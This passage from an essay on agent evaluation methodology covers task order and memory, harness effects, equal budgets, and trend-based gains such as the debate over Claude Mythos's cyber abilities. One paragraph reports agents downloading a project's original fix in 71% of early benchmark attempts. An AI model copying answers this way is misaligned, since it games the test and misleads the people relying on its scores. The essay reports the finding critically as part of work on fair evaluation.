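A rival method also needs a proper setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A researcher who spends weeks on a new method and an afternoon on its rival could mistake a difference in setup for a large improvement.

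### The order of the tasks

Task order can affect an agent with memory, which carries lessons from early tasks into later ones, but not an agent without memory, which starts each task afresh. Ye and colleagues found that the benchmarks' default order tends to put easier tasks first. In two of the three task sequences they plotted, the success rate without memory fell from about 75% at the start to below 40%. They then ran both methods on WebArena in two random orders.

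| Task order | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| First random order | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Second random order | 49.8% | 50.7% |

The agent scored 54.8% without memory, so ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain became an average loss of 4.5 points. In the first random order, ReasoningBank also lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 49.0% to 48.0%) and GPT-OSS-120B (from 40.6% to 37.0%).

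Shuffling didn't always do harm. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with tasks that involve images, ReasoningBank scored 56.0% and 56.4% in the random orders, compared with 54.9% without memory. Two random orders are also too few to show how much results vary with order. But users don't usually send an agent their easy requests first, so testing only in the default order is weak evidence of how memory would work for them. If an employer can sort the tasks by difficulty, the sorting is part of the method, and the comparison should include the effort it takes.

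### Wrong lessons from vague tasks

Ye and colleagues read some of the notes to find out why memory could make an agent worse. Many contained suggestions the agent couldn't follow. The model that wrote the notes lacked the information that the agent could only use a browser, so it repeatedly suggested using programming interfaces. Other notes included advice to get the user's confirmation, although no user was there to give it.

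Vague requests also produced irrelevant notes. One task was "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." To pass, the agent had to show a page for a mouth guard in the online shop, but it gave medical advice. The resulting note was to ask for symptoms and dental history before offering treatment. A grading fault had a similar effect. The agent correctly reported one day's spending as "$0.00", but the grader accepted only "0". The resulting note was to search the user's other accounts for missing orders.

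When the map site failed to load a route, the agent estimated the driving time from the straight-line distance between two points. This flawed method was good enough to answer whether a trip would take less than an hour, so it went into memory. The earlier it entered, the more often the agent used it later. Chance events like this can make runs with memory diverge. ReasoningBank made scores more variable in 8 of 12 groups of tasks with GPT-5 mini, but in only 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

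Ye and colleagues then gave the note-writing model the grader's criteria, the error messages from web pages and an instruction to avoid unsupported actions. ReasoningBank's score rose by 2.9 points in the first random order and 1.1 in the second. They report that these changes recovered 31% of the 4.5-point loss, although the average scores imply about 44%. In both orders, the agent still scored lower than it did without memory, so vague tasks and environments explain only part of the loss.

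### The same information

Even before this change, Ye and colleagues gave the note-writing model the true result of each attempt. They did this to remove the errors in the published versions, which relied on another language model's guess about whether the attempt had passed. An office agent rarely gets a reliable verdict on its work, so memory would probably help it less.

A new method can also score higher because it has access to something the baseline lacks. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the project's original fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed web access. If the new method alone had been able to search the web, its advantage could have come entirely from copied answers.

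Sometimes the information that the comparison method lacks is a good starting point. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a test by Rodrigues and colleagues of a language model that advised on the settings of a prediction program. The advice produced no measurable improvement on new data once a conventional search started from the same default settings. The one-sentence rules in Zeng and colleagues' audit are a similar case. Besides being the same for both methods, the text they receive should resemble what users will write, because AM-Bench's rankings changed when the instructions became incomplete.

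### The same budget

If the new office agent costs three times as much per task, the old one could make three attempts for the same money and submit the answer that at least two of them agree on. Suppose each attempt has an independent 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least two of the three are right is

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648,$$

or about 65%, which is the new agent's score. If a test could recognise a correct answer, the old agent would succeed on 93.6% of tasks ($1 - 0.4^3$). But if it always solves the same 60% of tasks and never the rest, repetition adds nothing. Researchers therefore have to run the repeated baseline rather than assume its score, and give both sides the same means of choosing an answer.

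*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argues for comparing agents on cost and accuracy together. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, who cite this argument, found that on their flight-delay task, keeping the best of three attempts with the smaller model worked almost as well as one attempt with the larger one and cost about a fifth as much at list prices.

Simple repeated attempts can also match elaborate search methods. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a system that repeatedly improves programs, with two simple alternatives on nine problems, at $20 per result. Independent attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and successive attempts that built on earlier ones did so on six.

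The same question arises when several agents share a task. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares a team with the best single agent at the same total cost, including the cost of writing and reading the team's messages. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents and teams that have equal numbers of reasoning tokens, using questions that require linking several facts. The single agents consistently matched or beat the teams. That result covers only reasoning, and teams might do better on work they can divide up.

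The result of a comparison depends on what counts towards the budget. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts every token the team's agents write, including hidden reasoning, and sets a limit for each task. It criticises an earlier study that matched only the average number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. In that study, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centrally managed team took 27.7. Each extra turn usually means rereading the conversation, which a count of written tokens leaves out. A comparison in dollars includes the rereading, but it depends on prices and on caching, which explained most of the 23-fold cost gap that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found.

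For a self-improving agent, the search also costs money. Spending $500 to evolve a prompt adds five cents per task over 10,000 tasks, but $5 per task over 100. A developer with only 100 tasks might do better to spend the money on extra attempts.

### The harness

Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's score comes from its harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that on long tasks, the choice of harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. *How good is your harness?* estimates that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model. On pharmacology tasks in *TxBench-PP* (2026), the pi harness beat Claude Code by 4.4 points with the same models, while upgrading from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 added 4.6 points.

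In other comparisons, the harness had a small effect on success but a large effect on cost or token use. *HarnessTax* (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's summary, it found that the harness changed cost far more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 AI research tasks and found that they ranked in the same order in every harness.

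Most such studies run each combination only once or twice, so they can't distinguish a harness effect from noise. Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and used reruns as a control. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks four of these models solved in each run.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
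| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

Switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. On the larger set of 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

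There were exceptions. On the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches its length limit. Thirty-four attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

These findings are compatible if a harness matters most when it creates or removes a specific obstacle. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, but with a model that could read only a limited amount of text at once. Established products have probably removed most such obstacles for popular models and common tasks.

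A new method for improving agents needs to be tested with more than one model and harness, and the old version needs to be rerun in each. Otherwise its gain may come from fixing a problem that other agents don't have.

### Measuring a gain against the trend

A method can pass all these comparisons and still be an ordinary improvement. To judge whether it is a step, you need to know how fast scores were already rising. Extend the past trend to the date of the new result, and divide the distance above the line by the usual monthly rise:

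$$\text{months ahead} = \frac{s - \hat{s}(t)}{b}$$

Here $s$ is the new score, $\hat{s}(t)$ is the score the trend predicts for that date, and $b$ is the rise per month. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by more than three points a month during 2025, so a five-point gain equaled about a month and a half of progress. If a method with that gain took three months to develop, waiting for new models would have raised the score more, unless the method's benefit carried over to those models.

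Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies this approach to a model rather than a method. Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations in April 2026, as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos was probably a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but the size of the jump is uncertain.

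The benchmarks in the index mostly test exploitation. Epoch had no benchmark for finding flaws that was hard enough to distinguish the best models, so it looked at real discoveries. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so part of the rise may come from a much larger search. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Measuring the gain in discovery itself would require giving an older model the same budget on the same code.

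### Which benchmark and which trend

How good Mythos looked depended partly on which tests people considered. Some early comparisons found it no better than GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, some of these used an earlier version of Mythos, and others relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. Newer, harder benchmarks revealed a gap between the two models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, but significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

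The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be uncertain. In ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in the index, the task is to take control of programs through known flaws, but only an estimated 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. A maximum of 100% would therefore count impossible tasks as room for improvement. Epoch instead treated 65% as a perfect score and found that the result was the same for any maximum of 50% or more.

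The choice of trend can matter even more. Suppose an index stood at 100 a year ago and a new model scores 138. If the index normally rises by two points a month, the trend predicts 124, and the model is seven months ahead. If it normally rises by three, the trend predicts 136, and the model is less than a month ahead. Someone who chooses the trend's starting date after seeing the result can get either answer. It is better to fix the benchmarks and the period in advance, or to show the result for several reasonable choices.

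A trend over time is only one possible comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos is not a break in the trend once you account for the time that had passed and for developers' renewed ability to build larger models. This needn't contradict Epoch. People defending a computer network need to know what attackers can do this year, whatever the cause, but finding out whether Anthropic has a better training method requires comparing Mythos with what a model of its size would normally achieve.

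A single result also can't distinguish a one-time step from the start of a faster trend. If later models fall back towards the old trend line, the new model had a temporary lead. If they improve at the old pace from the higher level, it was a step. If they keep moving further away from the line, progress has sped up.

### Whether small gains add up

A developer might object that these standards are too strict, because agents can improve through many small changes. Ten changes that each add one percentage point would raise the office agent from 60% to 70%. On a benchmark with 500 tasks and typical noise, confirming each change would take about 36 runs of each version. A developer who rejected every change that a few runs couldn't confirm would lose all ten points.

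But a developer can test the changes together instead of confirming each one separately. A total gain of ten points is large enough to detect with one or two runs each of the first and last versions. Both versions need the same model, budget and information, and the developer must not have used the test tasks to choose the changes. If the combined gain doesn't appear, the individual gains were probably noise, or they cancelled out.

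Real gains may also overlap. Two changes that each add three points alone might add only four together, because both help with some of the same tasks. To measure the overlap, a researcher can test the agent with neither change, with each one alone, and with both. Changes can undo each other's benefits too. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) found that evolved harnesses solved new tasks but failed some that the original could solve. If the Resolution Hypothesis is right, an automatic loop with noisy scores is bad at picking out small improvements.

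So far, the direct evidence on whether improvements accumulate is discouraging. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one coding harness. The share of tasks solved fluctuated around 30.5% with no significant upward trend (p = 0.231), while the number of tokens per task clearly rose. Liu and Han likewise ran Claude Opus 5 in the current version of Claude Code and in a version from a year earlier, and found that the number of the 45 hard problems solved differed by at most one. With so few tasks, they could easily have missed a gain of several points. Many releases are also meant to improve things these tests don't measure, such as convenience or support for newer models.

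Small gains can accumulate when the scoring is precise, as they did for the kernels in *CompoundingKernel*. For agents, the most convincing evidence of this would be a series of versions whose scores keep rising on a fixed set of held-out tasks, with the model and the cost per task unchanged. Removing each change from the final version in turn would then show which ones still contribute.
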